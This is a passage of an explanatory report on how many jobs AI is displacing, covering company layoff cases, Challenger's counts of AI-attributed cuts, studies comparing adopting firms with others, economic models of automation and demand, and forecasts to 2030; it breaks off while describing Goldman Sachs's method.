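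### Commonwealth Bank's reversal

Commonwealth Bank, which employs about 50,000 people, said in July 2025 that it would cut 45 customer service jobs. It had introduced an AI voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, arguing that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones.

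The bank backed down in August. It apologised, admitted that the 45 jobs were not redundant, and let the staff choose whether to keep their jobs, move to another role or leave.

Even the bank's own figure of 2,000 calls a week was a weak justification. Divided among 45 full-time workers, that is about 44 calls each, which would fill a working week only if calls averaged about 50 minutes. The union and the tribunal pressed the bank to defend its arithmetic. Most American office workers have no union to do that, so a similar mistake at an American firm could easily go unnoticed outside the firm.

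### Lasting cuts at Salesforce and IBM

Salesforce sells software for managing customers, and its AI agents, called Agentforce, are one of its main products. In September 2025 chief executive Marc Benioff said on a podcast that the company had reduced its customer support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000. He said the agents had held about 1.5 million customer conversations, roughly as many as the human staff over the same period, and that customers were about equally satisfied with both.

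Salesforce said it eliminated some of the 4,000 support jobs without layoffs, by not replacing engineers who left and by moving hundreds of others into sales and similar work. The company still has 4,000 fewer support jobs, and it has a financial interest in publicizing the cuts because it sells the same AI agents to customers.

In December 2025, The Information reported that a Salesforce executive had said the company had been more confident in language models a year earlier, and that Salesforce was adding more fixed rules to Agentforce to make its agents predictable. Salesforce did not announce that it was rebuilding its support department.

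IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told Bloomberg in May 2023 that AI could replace 30 percent of the company's 26,000 or so back-office employees within five years, or roughly 7,800 people, and that IBM would slow or pause hiring for such jobs. Two years later, he told The Wall Street Journal that AI agents had taken over the work of a couple of hundred people in human resources, which is under 3 percent of 7,800. Other back-office departments may have shrunk too, but Krishna gave no figure for them.

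Krishna also said that although IBM had displaced personnel staff, its total employment had risen because the savings had paid for more programmers and salespeople. In November 2025 IBM announced a further cut of a low single-digit percentage of its workforce of about 270,000, with each percentage point equal to about 2,700 jobs. In February 2026 its head of human resources said that IBM would triple entry-level hiring in the United States that year and had rewritten junior job descriptions to suit work done alongside AI.

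### Block's cut of 4,000

Block, which owns the payment services Square and Cash App, made the largest of the five cuts relative to its size. In February 2026 its co-founder and chief executive, Jack Dorsey, announced that the company would go from more than 10,000 employees to just under 6,000. He explained that AI tools allowed much smaller teams to do more, and said most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. Block's share price jumped more than 20 percent.

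Critics pointed out that Block had grown from fewer than 4,000 employees in 2019 to more than 12,000 by 2023. Dorsey then acknowledged that the company had overhired during the pandemic and that running Square and Cash App as two separate organisations had been a mistake. Even after the cut, Block had about 50% more employees than in 2019. AI may well let 6,000 people run the company, but a firm that tripled its staff in four years might have found many of these savings without it. Block's announcement doesn't show how much of the cut each cause explains, and outsiders can't tell.

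The jump in Block's share price suggests why a chief executive would rather present 4,000 lost jobs as the result of adopting AI early than admit to weak planning and look careless. CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026) names the social media company Snap and the software maker Atlassian among others that also cited AI for large cuts during the year.

### How a layoff comes to be counted as an AI layoff

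Most news stories about the number of jobs lost to AI rely on Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs. Each month it publishes a count of the job cuts US employers have announced, sorted by the reason the employer gave. It has counted AI separately since 2023. Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026) gives the latest totals. Earlier ones come from BenefitsPRO (2025), Trading Economics' *November US Job Cuts Remain Elevated* and Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026). The figures below for August to October are what remains after subtracting the other periods.

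| Period | Announced cuts blamed on AI | Share of all announced cuts |
|---|---|---|
| January–November 2025 | 54,694 | Under 5% |
| March 2026 | 15,341 | 25% |
| January–July 2026 | 112,713 | 24% |
| August–October 2026 | 8,688 | 6% |
| November 2026 | 20,992 | 28% |
| January–November 2026 | 142,393 | 21% |

AI's share of announced job cuts more than quadrupled in a year, but the number of cuts blamed on AI rose only 2.6-fold. The share rose faster because other cuts fell. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) counts 692,510 announced cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, down 41 percent from 2025, when the federal government made large reductions. Government cuts fell by 92 percent.

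The monthly figures swing too much to show a trend. Employers attributed 1,265 job cuts to AI in October and more than sixteen times as many in November. A few announcements probably explain the jump. Consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts in November, the sector's highest monthly total since at least 2012. That month, Procter & Gamble announced that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030, citing AI as one of its reasons. Insurers and technology firms together announced only 12,660 cuts, so even if they had attributed every one to AI, more than 8,000 of the AI cuts would have come from other industries, most likely consumer products.

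Procter & Gamble's plan is a poor fit for the claim about office work. Product supply means making and shipping goods, so many of these jobs are in factories and warehouses. The cuts are spread over about four years, but they are all counted in the month they were announced. Some may never happen, since the firm can change its plans before 2030.

The 142,393 cuts attributed to AI are a small share of all layoffs. They average about 13,000 a month, while American employers made 1.6 million layoffs and discharges in October 2026. That average is also about a tenth of the 125,000 a month that Briggs's forecast implies. But Challenger counts only cuts that employers announce, which leaves out most small firms and every post that a firm quietly stops filling.

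*List of Companies Announcing AI-Driven Layoffs* (Duarte, 2025), updated to 2 October 2026, counts more than 170,000 people affected during 2026, while Challenger's total to the end of October was about 121,000. Duarte draws on company disclosures, earnings calls and press reports that mention AI or automation as a reason for the layoffs, and someone has to decide in each case whether a passing mention counts.

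### Too much blame on AI, or too little

Critics say firms use AI as an excuse for job cuts. *AI-Led Job Disruption Will Escalate*, by the advisory firm Forrester, calls this "AI washing", where a company cuts jobs now to save money but blames AI it plans to use later. It says many firms announcing AI layoffs have no mature, tested AI system ready to do the work. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour-data company Lightcast, told Human Resources Director that claims of mass replacement do not match the labour data.

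The charge that firms use AI as an excuse for layoffs partly fits Block, since Dorsey accepted that the company had overhired. It fits Salesforce less well, because its agents were already handling half of the conversations when Benioff spoke. A useful test for any announcement is whether the firm can say what work the AI now does and how much of it. Klarna and Commonwealth Bank could both do so, but Commonwealth Bank's number turned out not to support the cut.

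The opposite charge is that firms under-report job cuts caused by AI. A company that expects trouble from its staff, its union or politicians has a reason to call such cuts "restructuring". In March 2025, New York State added a question on automation to the notices that employers must file before large layoffs. Almost no employer had answered yes by early 2026, although some of those filing had talked publicly about AI making their staff more productive. The answers don't show whether these firms thought AI hadn't caused their layoffs or were unwilling to say on an official form that it had.

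Hiring provides better evidence of hidden effects. Goldman Sachs economist Ronnie Walker reviewed what managers at nearly all the large companies in the S&P 500 share index said about their third-quarter 2025 results. *What CEOs say about AI and what they mean about layoffs* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports that managers attributed just over 15 percent of the layoffs they discussed to AI. Companies that discussed AI in connection with their workforce had cut job openings more sharply than others that year.

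Walker's result does not prove that AI caused the cuts in openings. Companies that talked most about tariffs also cut openings disproportionately, and some said they would offset the cost of tariffs by hiring less and investing in AI. At these firms, higher tariffs could explain both the talk of AI and the cuts in openings. Walker found no link between exposure to AI and labour-market outcomes across the economy.

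Both charges are probably right about different firms. Companies courting investors have a motive to exaggerate AI's role in job cuts, while companies that shrink by attrition, as Klarna now plans to, are not counted. So the Challenger figure could be too high or too low as an estimate of displacement, though it is a decent record of how often employers choose to cite AI when they announce cuts.

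### How many cuts firms take back

Forrester expects AI to take about 6 percent of US jobs by 2030, but it also predicts that firms will quietly reverse more than half of the layoffs they attribute to AI once they discover how hard it is to do the work without people. Challenger counted 214,218 job cuts that employers attributed to AI from 2023 to November 2026. If Forrester's prediction held for those cuts, firms would restore more than 107,000 jobs.

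Nobody has counted restored jobs, and the word "quietly" makes the prediction hard to check. A firm might rehire the same people, fill the same post under a new title, or send the work to a contractor abroad. Rehiring the same people would clearly be a reversal, but sending the work abroad doesn't give the worker's job back. American employers hire about 5.4 million people a month, so even 107,000 such hires spread over two years would not be noticeable in the national figures.

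The five cases give the prediction limited support. Commonwealth Bank completely reversed its cut of 45 jobs. Klarna partly reversed its cuts but still plans to shrink. Salesforce and Block each removed about 4,000 positions, and neither announced a general reversal in the months that followed. IBM hired in other parts of the company rather than restoring the personnel jobs. One or two of the five firms reversed their decision, depending on whether Klarna is counted, but the reversals covered a tiny share of the jobs cut.

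Rehiring also appears rare in company records. In 2025 Visier, which sells workforce analysis software, examined data on 2.4 million employees at 142 companies and found that about 5 percent of laid-off workers were later rehired by the same employer. That figure covers layoffs of every kind, and many AI layoffs were too recent for employers to have reversed them. Still, AI layoffs would have to be reversed at ten times that rate for Forrester to be right, if rehiring means bringing back the same workers.

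Regret is much more common than rehiring. In a 2025 survey by the workforce-planning software company Orgvue, 39 percent of business leaders said they had made staff redundant because of AI, and 55 percent of those said they had made wrong decisions about the redundancies. A manager can regret whom the firm cut, how quickly it acted, or how it announced the cuts, and still not want the jobs back. Forrester and Orgvue also have a commercial interest in the conclusion that firms should plan cuts more carefully, since they sell advice or tools for that planning.

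As AI improves, past reversals become less useful for predicting how new cuts will turn out. Klarna resumed hiring people after using 2024 models, and Commonwealth Bank's bot dates from 2025. A firm that tries the same thing with late-2026 agents may find that fewer customers need a person. It will still have to estimate its workload correctly, which Commonwealth Bank failed to do.

### Comparing adopters with other firms

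One company's experience cannot show what would have happened to its staff without AI, so researchers try to find out by comparing many firms that adopt AI with many that don't.

*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025), by the Harvard economists Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, is the best-known comparison of firms that adopted generative AI with firms that didn't. It uses online résumés and job advertisements covering nearly 62 million workers at 285,000 American firms from 2015 to 2025. Firms rarely announce when they start using AI, so the economists counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for an "integrator", someone hired to build generative AI into the firm's work. About 10,600 firms, under 4 percent, had done so.

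They then used a method called difference-in-differences. It takes the change in junior employment at adopters and subtracts the change at other firms over the same period:

effect = (adopters after − adopters before) − (others after − others before)

Starting in early 2023, junior employment at firms that adopted AI fell relative to other firms, by roughly 8 percent after six quarters, while senior employment kept rising. The other firms serve as an estimate of what would have happened to adopters without AI. Most of the drop came from slower hiring, and adopters did not dismiss juniors at a higher rate.

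Comparing firms that adopted AI with firms that didn't works only if both groups would otherwise have followed the same path. Growing firms may adopt first, because they have money to spend and new departments to organise. To reduce this problem, Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger also compared junior with senior workers inside the same firm, which cancels out anything that affects the whole firm equally. The result could still be misleading if something besides AI affected juniors in particular at the adopting firms. This is a real possibility, because the technology industry hired many beginners in 2021 and early 2022 and stopped when interest rates rose.

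Revelio Labs, a company that collects workforce data from online profiles, used the same definition of an adopter and got a seemingly opposite result. In its *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026), adopters' headcount grew 27 percent more than other firms' after October 2022, with senior headcount growing 31 percent more and junior headcount 6 percent more. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, by contrast, found that junior headcount at adopters fell relative to other firms.

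Revelio Labs reports that adopters were already growing faster before they adopted AI, which could account for much of the 27 percent. If adopters had always grown by 10 percent a year and other firms by 4 percent, and AI had changed nothing, adopters would have pulled about 23 percent ahead between October 2022 and mid-2026. Identifying adopters by their job advertisements makes the problem worse, because a shrinking firm is unlikely to advertise for AI integrators. Revelio Labs says a separate comparison that identified adopters by their spending on AI gave broadly similar results. That comparison avoids the problem with job advertisements, but it could still be skewed because prosperous firms tend to buy new things.

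In both studies, juniors did worse than seniors at firms that adopted AI. The gap in Revelio Labs' figures is 25 percentage points, which is too large to dismiss as noise but could partly be an after-effect of the hiring boom. It is less certain that these firms employ fewer juniors than they would have without AI.

Neither study can measure the net effect on all jobs. If an adopter wins customers from its rivals, it may add 100 staff while the rivals lose 150. The comparison would show adopters growing even though the economy had lost 50 jobs. Amodei expects AI to spread this way, with start-ups taking customers from slower companies, so stable or growing headcounts at adopters do not refute his forecast. But they are evidence against the simpler idea that a firm that adopts AI soon starts making large cuts to its office staff.

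Firms can also change the jobs they keep. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, by Wang, Wei and Wang of Purdue University (2026), covers 9.4 million American job advertisements from January 2021 to June 2025. The researchers used a language model to list the tasks in each advertisement and identify those that generative AI could speed up substantially, giving each vacancy an exposure score. Average exposure fell through 2023 and later partly recovered.

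The average AI exposure of a firm's vacancies can fall in two ways. The firm may advertise fewer of the exposed jobs, or it may remove exposed tasks from the jobs it still advertises. For example, a firm might have half its vacancies for copywriters, with an exposure of 0.8, and half for site managers, with an exposure of 0.2, which gives an average of 0.5. If it cuts copywriters to 40 percent of vacancies and rewrites their job so that its exposure is 0.7, the average drops to 0.4. The change in the mix of jobs accounts for 0.06 of the fall and the rewriting for 0.05. Together these exceed the actual fall by 0.01 because the rewritten job now makes up a smaller share of vacancies.

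From the third quarter of 2023, changes in the mix of jobs explained 52 percent of the fall in exposure to AI, and rewriting job duties explained 39 percent. The combined effect of the two explained the rest. For senior jobs, the change in mix explained 71 percent. Junior jobs changed in both ways, so a beginner in late 2025 probably faced fewer openings of the old kind and different duties in those that remained.

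The Purdue study has no comparison group of firms without AI. Exposure began to fall when technology companies, which advertise many highly exposed jobs, were cutting back for other reasons, so some of the 52 percent probably reflects that slump. The rewriting of jobs is harder to attribute to interest rates, because a firm that only wanted fewer copywriters would not need to change their duties.

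## Why automating tasks can cut, keep or add jobs

When AI takes over some of an occupation's tasks, the occupation can end up with fewer people, the same number or more, because automation changes the price of the work, how much of it customers buy and what other work exists. Some firms that adopted AI shrank, while others grew or kept hiring people for jobs whose duties had changed. Total employment across an economy could also rise or fall.

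### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, describe three effects on the demand for labour, which they measure as the total wages employers pay. The displacement effect occurs when machines take over tasks, so that a smaller share of an industry's income goes to workers. This can happen without anyone being dismissed. The productivity effect raises demand for people in the tasks that machines don't do, because cheaper production lets the economy produce more. New tasks in which people have an advantage also raise demand for labour, through the reinstatement effect.

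Suppose an industry has $100 billion in revenue and pays 60 percent of it in wages. If software takes over enough tasks to cut that share to 50 percent, total wages fall from $60 billion to $50 billion unless revenue grows. Revenue growth of 20 percent would bring total wages back to $60 billion, and faster growth would raise them further.

A less impressive technology can therefore be worse for workers than a more impressive one. Acemoglu and Restrepo worry more about "so-so technologies", which are just good enough to replace people but save little money. Their example is automated customer service, which replaced human agents without raising productivity much. An AI system that does a job for 95 percent of the worker's cost removes the same tasks as one that does it for 5 percent, but it leaves far less money to spend on anything else.

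Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that automation reduced American labour demand by 0.48 percent a year from 1947 to 1987, while new tasks raised it by 0.47 percent. From 1987 to 2017, automation reduced it by 0.70 percent a year and new tasks raised it by only 0.35 percent. Labour demand per person still grew in the later period because productivity kept rising, but its growth slowed from 2.5 percent a year to 1.33 percent.

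They inferred automation and new tasks from the share of each industry's income that went to workers, rather than observing tasks directly. After allowing for changes in wages and the cost of capital, they counted any remaining fall in that share as automation and any remaining rise as new tasks. They would therefore also count a fall caused by weaker unions or higher profit margins as automation. If an industry automated old tasks and added new ones in the same five years, this method captures only the difference, so it underestimates both.

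Job titles are more direct evidence of new work. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) cites an estimate by Autor and others that about 60 percent of American employment in 2018 was in job titles that did not exist in 1940. But new titles accumulate slowly. Those added between 2000 and 2018 accounted for 9.9 percent of work in 2018, and those added during the 1990s for 11.4 percent in 2000. Over the four years to the end of 2030, the 2000 to 2018 pace would put about 3.6 million people in new kinds of job, and the 1990s pace about 7.5 million. Briggs's forecast implies 6 million displaced over the same period, so new work at these rates might or might not keep up. Some people with new titles would otherwise have held old ones, so not every job with a new title is an additional job.

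### When cheaper work means more work

The productivity effect can also operate inside a single industry, if lower prices bring in enough customers. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, shows when this happens. Let *A* be output per worker, *w* the wage, *p* the price, *D(p)* the amount customers buy at that price and *L* employment. If competition forces firms to charge what the labour costs, then

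p = w / A

and the number of workers needed is the amount sold divided by output per worker:

L = D(p) / A

Let *e* be the price elasticity of demand, meaning that a 1 percent price cut raises sales by about *e* percent. If *e* is the same at every price, sales are a constant *k* times p^(−e). Substituting for *p* gives

L = k × w^(−e) × A^(e − 1)

If wages stay the same, multiplying output per worker by *A* therefore multiplies employment by A^(e − 1). The table shows what happens when each worker produces 50 percent more (*A* = 1.5).

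| Elasticity *e* | Price | Sales | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −33% | +22% | −18% |
| 1 | −33% | +50% | No change |
| 2 | −33% | +125% | +50% |

Productivity gains add jobs when the elasticity of demand is above 1 and cut them when it is below 1. The size of the gain affects only how many jobs are added or cut. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports productivity gains from AI of 15 to 30 percent in most experiments in real workplaces. With a 30 percent gain and an elasticity of 0.5, employment would fall by 12 percent, or by less if AI speeds up only some of a worker's tasks.

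The formula rests on the assumptions that customers' incomes and workers' wages stay the same, labour is the only cost, and firms pass on the whole saving to customers. AI also has to make workers more productive without replacing them entirely, which Bessen considers by far the most common result of past automation.

AI's effect on jobs depends heavily on how much of the saving reaches customers through lower prices. If half of the saving goes to the AI provider or to the firm's profits, a 50 percent rise in output per worker cuts the price by only a sixth. Even with a demand elasticity of 2, sales then rise by 44 percent and employment falls by 4 percent. The elasticity would have to exceed about 2.2 for the industry to add jobs.

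The cotton industry shows how automation can first add jobs and later cut them. In the nineteenth century, output per American textile worker rose nearly thirtyfold and consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so the industry needed more than three times as much labour. Bessen explains that the average adult had one set of clothes early in that century, and there was a large unmet demand for more. By the middle of the twentieth century most people had plenty of clothes, and further price cuts did little to increase sales of cloth. Mills weaving cotton and synthetic fabric employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011, though foreign competition caused some of the later losses.

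### The Jevons paradox and the last 10 percent of a job

In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons noticed that more efficient steam engines had increased the use of coal, because coal power became worth using for more purposes. Angelo (2026) reports in *A 160-year-old paradox explains why AI will create more lawyers and accountants* that Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, expects AI to increase demand for professional services in the same way. If legal advice becomes much cheaper, people who now sign contracts without reading them may start asking a lawyer to review them.

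The Jevons paradox is the case in which *e* is above 1, but it adds jobs only if people still do some of the extra work. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) gives both conditions: demand for the occupation's work must respond strongly to price, and technology must not easily replace the human skills involved. For example, cheaper legal advice creates no jobs for lawyers if AI also gives the additional advice.

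Amodei relied on this argument in May 2026, when he said that the last 10 percent of a job would grow to fill people's time. According to Lichtenberg, he added that this makes them about ten times as productive. In the formula, *A* is then 10, so the occupation must sell ten times as much work to keep everyone employed. At an elasticity of 0.8, close to the break-even point, employment would still fall by 37 percent, and at 0.5 it would fall by 68 percent. His remark describes workers who keep their jobs, but whether most do depends on how much more work customers buy.

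Automation can also attract customers by improving quality. Gans argues in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that when a job's tasks depend on one another, a worker freed from routine ones can do the rest better. A manager who no longer handles scheduling can prepare more carefully for a hard negotiation, and a better result may be worth more to the client even at the same price. This is most plausible where human judgement limits the quality of the whole service. It is less plausible for data entry, which requires little judgement once the typing is automated.

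Gans also points out that after automation, firms can combine the remaining tasks of several old jobs or create new jobs. For example, a hospital could have one specialist supervise its AI models while a doctor concentrates on advising colleagues.

### Whether AI takes the expert or the inexpert part

Automation can also change who qualifies for a job. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) treats an occupation as a bundle of expert and inexpert tasks. When automation removes the inexpert tasks, workers spend more time on the difficult ones. Fewer people qualify, so employment falls relative to other occupations and pay rises. When automation removes the expert tasks, more people can do the remaining work, so employment rises and pay falls.

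Their main example is two kinds of clerk whose routine work computers took over between 1980 and 2018. Accounting clerks lost basic bookkeeping and kept the problem-solving. Inventory clerks lost the more skilled part, such as checking stock against specifications and computing prices, and kept counting and stocking.

| Occupation | Jobs in 1980 | Jobs in 2018 | Hourly pay in 1980, adjusted for inflation | Hourly pay in 2018 |
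|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 occupations. They measured expertise by how rare the words in each task's description were, reasoning that specialised work needs specialised vocabulary. They concede that the number of accounting clerks may have fallen simply because firms needed only so much bookkeeping. They rule this out in their theory by assuming an elasticity above 1.

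Language models can take expert tasks as well as routine ones, so some occupations may change as inventory clerks' work did, with lower wages and more workers. Thompson told MIT Sloan that this happened to taxi drivers when satellite navigation made their knowledge of local streets lose its value, leaving "lower wages, but many more drivers". An AI that drafts competent contracts might likewise let people without a law degree do some of a lawyer's work. Employment figures would look healthy, but experienced lawyers could still lose much of their income. The theory assumes, however, that people do the remaining tasks. If AI soon takes those too, there is no job for newcomers to enter.

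### Why cheaper AI might displace fewer people

*Displacement Is Endogenous* (Fofanah, 2026) found that AI displaced fewer workers as it got cheaper in a simulated labour market. In this "search-and-matching" model, 300 people and a large supply of AI systems apply for the same positions. People need time to find a suitable vacancy, while the AI systems read every posting instantly and apply to five firms at once. Firms hire the cheapest adequate applicant and open new positions when the extra sales would justify the cost. The elasticity of demand is 2.

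| Cost of AI as a share of the human wage | Positions at the end | Human workers dismissed per run | Rise in unemployment rate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 312 | 22 | 4.1 |
| 80% | 297 | 22 | 7.0 |
| 90% | 290 | 0 | 7.5 |
| 100% | 277 | 0 | 9.2 |

Without AI, the firms had about 250 positions. Cheap AI led them to expand much more, and people got some of the new positions. When AI cost as much as a person, firms dismissed nobody, but they expanded less, and AI still filled many of the vacancies. All the harm in that case came through hiring, so layoff counts would not show any of it. This is close to Acemoglu and Restrepo's worry about "so-so technologies".

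The simulation also showed that when AI can fill whole positions, demand has to respond far more strongly than Bessen's formula requires to keep people in work. Under the formula, a demand elasticity of 2 should mean more jobs as workers become more productive, but human employment fell at every price because AI held about a third of the positions. Unemployment rose by 7.2 points at an elasticity of 1.5 and by 0.7 points at an elasticity of 4.

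Fofanah chose the numbers to show a mechanism, so the 4.1-point figure is not a forecast for any country. The simulated market has far fewer positions than workers even before AI arrives, and wages never fall to restore lost jobs. The simulations don't test AI costs below 70 percent of the human wage, so they don't show what happens when AI costs a tenth as much. The tested range is still relevant when a person has to check AI's work. In the earlier example of a $15 accounting task, the full cost of using AI was about 83 percent of the worker's.

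### How the escape could fail

People who expect mass displacement accept that earlier automation ended with more jobs, but they argue that the same mechanisms won't work again. Their reasons concern new tasks, demand and time.

Acemoglu and Restrepo's reinstatement effect requires new tasks that people do better, or at a lower relative cost, than machines. Spreadsheets created work for financial analysts but could not do the analysis themselves. If AI is a general substitute for labour, as Amodei argues, it can learn new tasks about as soon as they appear, and the new work brings no new jobs. Nobody can test this directly. The Harvard economist Eric Maskin, quoted in Chicago Booth Review's *Even Economists Aren’t Sure What AI Will Do to the Job Market* (2026), expects many job losses but says the number of new jobs is still unknown.

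The estimates for 1987–2017 suggest that labour demand per person would still have grown by about 1 percent a year if no new tasks had appeared and nothing else had been different. For it to shrink, automation would have had to reduce labour demand by more than about 1.7 percent a year, well over twice the actual rate, assuming productivity growth stayed the same. Automation that fast would probably raise productivity too, so the threshold may be higher. For Amodei's forecast to come true, AI would therefore have to take the new tasks and also take the old ones much faster than computers did. Lower labour demand could also lead to lower wages, with most people still employed.

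Demand can also run out, as it did for cloth. Suppose an industry's elasticity is 2 until customers buy three times as much as before, after which they want no more at any price. Employment rises until workers are about 1.7 times as productive, when the industry has 73 percent more jobs. It then falls, returning to its starting level when productivity has tripled and dropping 70 percent below that level when productivity has risen tenfold. Early job growth in such an industry would be a poor guide to its future, especially if AI improves quickly. Demand for some office work may reach its limit soon, since a company needs only one set of audited accounts a year. Demand for software might be able to grow much more.

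Even if enough new work appears, it may come too late or in the wrong place. In Esposito and Zhang's model, AI lowers costs at existing firms right away, while new products need time to develop and find customers. A sudden gain in AI's efficiency immediately cuts paid hours by 4.6 percent, the equivalent of about 7.5 million American jobs. If the same gain spreads over seven years, hours dip by only about a quarter of a percent, or 400,000 jobs. In the model, job losses over the next few years therefore depend more on how fast firms adopt AI than on how good it eventually becomes.

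New firms provided much of the recovery in the computer era. Esposito and Zhang calculate that from 1982 to 1998, firms in their first year added an average of 2.8 million American jobs annually, while existing firms together lost about 1 million. In industries more exposed to automation, older firms fell behind by the early 1980s. Newer ones may have caught up later, but that estimate is too imprecise to rely on. Workers at older firms may lose their jobs before the new firms that could hire them exist.

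### What displaced workers lose

Briggs and his colleague Dong at Goldman Sachs write that in the past, technology had no noticeable effect on the national unemployment rate after two years. In April 2026, two other economists at the bank, Pierfrancesco Mei and Jessica Rindels, studied individual workers. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman just looked at 40 years of data on the ‘scarring’ effects*, reports that they followed more than 20,000 Americans, some born in the 1950s and 1960s and others in the 1980s, and picked out those who lost jobs in the occupations that technology was shrinking fastest.

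Over the ten years after they lost their jobs, these workers' real earnings grew nearly 10 percentage points less than those of people who were never displaced, and 5 points less than those of people displaced from other occupations. A worker on $60,000 who would otherwise have had a 15 percent rise over the decade would be earning about $6,000 a year less by the end of it. These workers also took about a month longer to find work than other displaced workers, and their pay had fallen by over 3 percent more when they were rehired. Mei and Rindels mainly blame "occupational downgrading", in which people move to more routine jobs because the technology that removed their old job also reduced the value of their skills.

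Recessions widened the gaps between these workers and other displaced workers. The one-month gap in job search time grew by about three weeks, and the gaps in the risks of becoming unemployed again and of leaving the labour force each grew by 5 percentage points. Firms cut routine jobs most in downturns, so a recession before 2030 could bring forward AI layoffs that would otherwise be spread over many years.

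People who took vocational or technical training within three years of losing a job had about 2 percentage points more wage growth over the decade and were 10 percentage points less likely to become unemployed again. Some of that difference may reflect who signs up for training. Young, college-educated and urban workers lost about half as much as others because they changed occupations more easily and moved into more analytical work. AI may make that move harder, since analytical office work is now among the things it does best.

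## Forecasts that put a number on jobs lost by 2030

How many jobs AI removes depends on prices, demand and new kinds of work that nobody can measure in advance, so forecasters use simplified methods. The World Economic Forum surveys employers about their plans and scales up the answers; its best-known total is 92 million jobs. Forrester scores occupations, and its best-known total is 10.4 million. Goldman Sachs assumes a productivity gain and multiplies it by a ratio from earlier technologies, and its best-known total is 15 million. Each total covers a different combination of country, period and cause.

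### What employers told the World Economic Forum

The World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2025* (2025) estimates that 92 million jobs will disappear worldwide between 2025 and 2030 and that 170 million will appear, a net gain of 78 million. Those totals cover every large trend in the survey, including climate policy, trade barriers, ageing populations and the cost of living. Employers expected AI and information processing to remove 9 million jobs, about a tenth of the jobs lost, and to create 11 million.

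The survey ran from May to September 2024 and covered 1,043 companies with a total of 14.1 million employees. Each company named up to five of its main job roles that it expected to grow over the next five years, up to five that would shrink and up to five that would stay level, and estimated the size of the changes. The World Economic Forum averaged the answers for each role and multiplied the average by the number of people who do that job, using data from the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency.

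Suppose 100 firms forecast how their number of payroll clerks will change. Sixty expect to cut it by 20 percent, twenty expect to raise it by 10 percent, and twenty expect no change. Ignoring the Forum's weighting by workforce size, the average is a 10 percent fall. If the world has 5 million payroll clerks, the forecast loss is 500,000 jobs. That loss may include clerks who retire and are not replaced, as well as those who are dismissed.

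The forecast covers 1.18 billion employees, so each surveyed employee represents about 84 others. It excludes another 1.58 billion because the survey had too few answers about their jobs. The Forum targeted companies with at least 500 staff and left out small firms and informal work. The labour data had no occupational figures for China, so the Forum assumed that China has the same mix of jobs as the rest of the world.

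Farmworkers account for the largest expected gain, 35 million jobs, or 45 percent of the net increase, mainly because of the green transition. The 78 million figure is therefore little reassurance to office workers, since employers expect clerks and secretaries to be among the groups that shrink most. Employers' expectations can also change quickly. In the 2023 edition they expected moderate growth in jobs for graphic designers, but two years later graphic designers ranked just outside the ten fastest-declining roles. The 2025 forecast is already dated, because managers answered the survey before firms had the AI agents of 2025 and 2026.

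The same employers expected the share of tasks that people do mostly by themselves to fall from 47 percent to about a third by 2030. They still forecast more jobs, so they evidently did not expect to dismiss workers in proportion to the tasks that machines took over.

### Forrester's occupations and McKinsey's hours

Forrester's *AI And Automation Will Take 6% Of US Jobs By 2030* comes closest to forecasting how many jobs AI will displace by 2030, though only for the United States. Forrester predicts 10.4 million lost jobs, including those lost to older kinds of automation. It attributes half of them, 5.2 million or about 3 percent of US jobs, to generative AI, including agents built on it. In its 2023 forecast, generative AI accounted for only 29 percent of the losses. Forrester also expects AI to strongly change another 20 percent of jobs without eliminating them.

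Forrester's press release confusingly describes its figure of 10.4 million jobs as 6 percent of American "job losses". Employers made 21.2 million layoffs and discharges in 2025, so 6 percent of five such years would be about 6.4 million. The 10.4 million only makes sense as 6.1 percent of all jobs. Forrester restricts the full report to clients, so outsiders cannot check how it scored the occupations.

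Forrester expects no mass replacement by 2030, partly because it would require labour productivity to grow much faster. If 20 percent of workers lost their jobs and output stayed the same, output per worker would rise by 25 percent, which would be hard to miss in official statistics. The argument is a good check on claims that AI has already replaced large numbers of people, but it doesn't rule out a jump in productivity between now and 2030.

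The McKinsey Global Institute, the consultancy's research arm, estimated in *Jobs Lost, Jobs Gained* (2017) that automation could displace 400 million workers worldwide by 2030 in its middle scenario, 800 million in its fastest and almost none in its slowest. McKinsey estimated which activities machines could perform and then varied how quickly firms would adopt the technology, so most of the range comes from assumptions about adoption.

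McKinsey's later work on the United States mostly counts hours. *Generative AI and the Future of Work in America* (2023) estimated that by 2030 machines could take over activities that fill up to 30 percent of working hours, and that 12 million people might need to change occupation, some of them for reasons other than AI. *Agents, Robots, and Us* (2025) estimated that existing technology could in theory automate 57 percent of working hours, a measure of exposure with no date attached. Only the 12 million figure resembles a forecast of displacement, and it includes people who change occupation without being dismissed.

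### How Goldman Sachs gets from productivity to displacement

Goldman Sachs starts with the economy as a whole. Its economists expect generative AI to raise output per worker by about 15 percent once firms have fully adopted it, which over ten years means about 1.4 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year. They then ask how many workers lost their jobs for each point of productivity that earlier technologies added:

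share of workers displaced = productivity gain × displacement per point of gain

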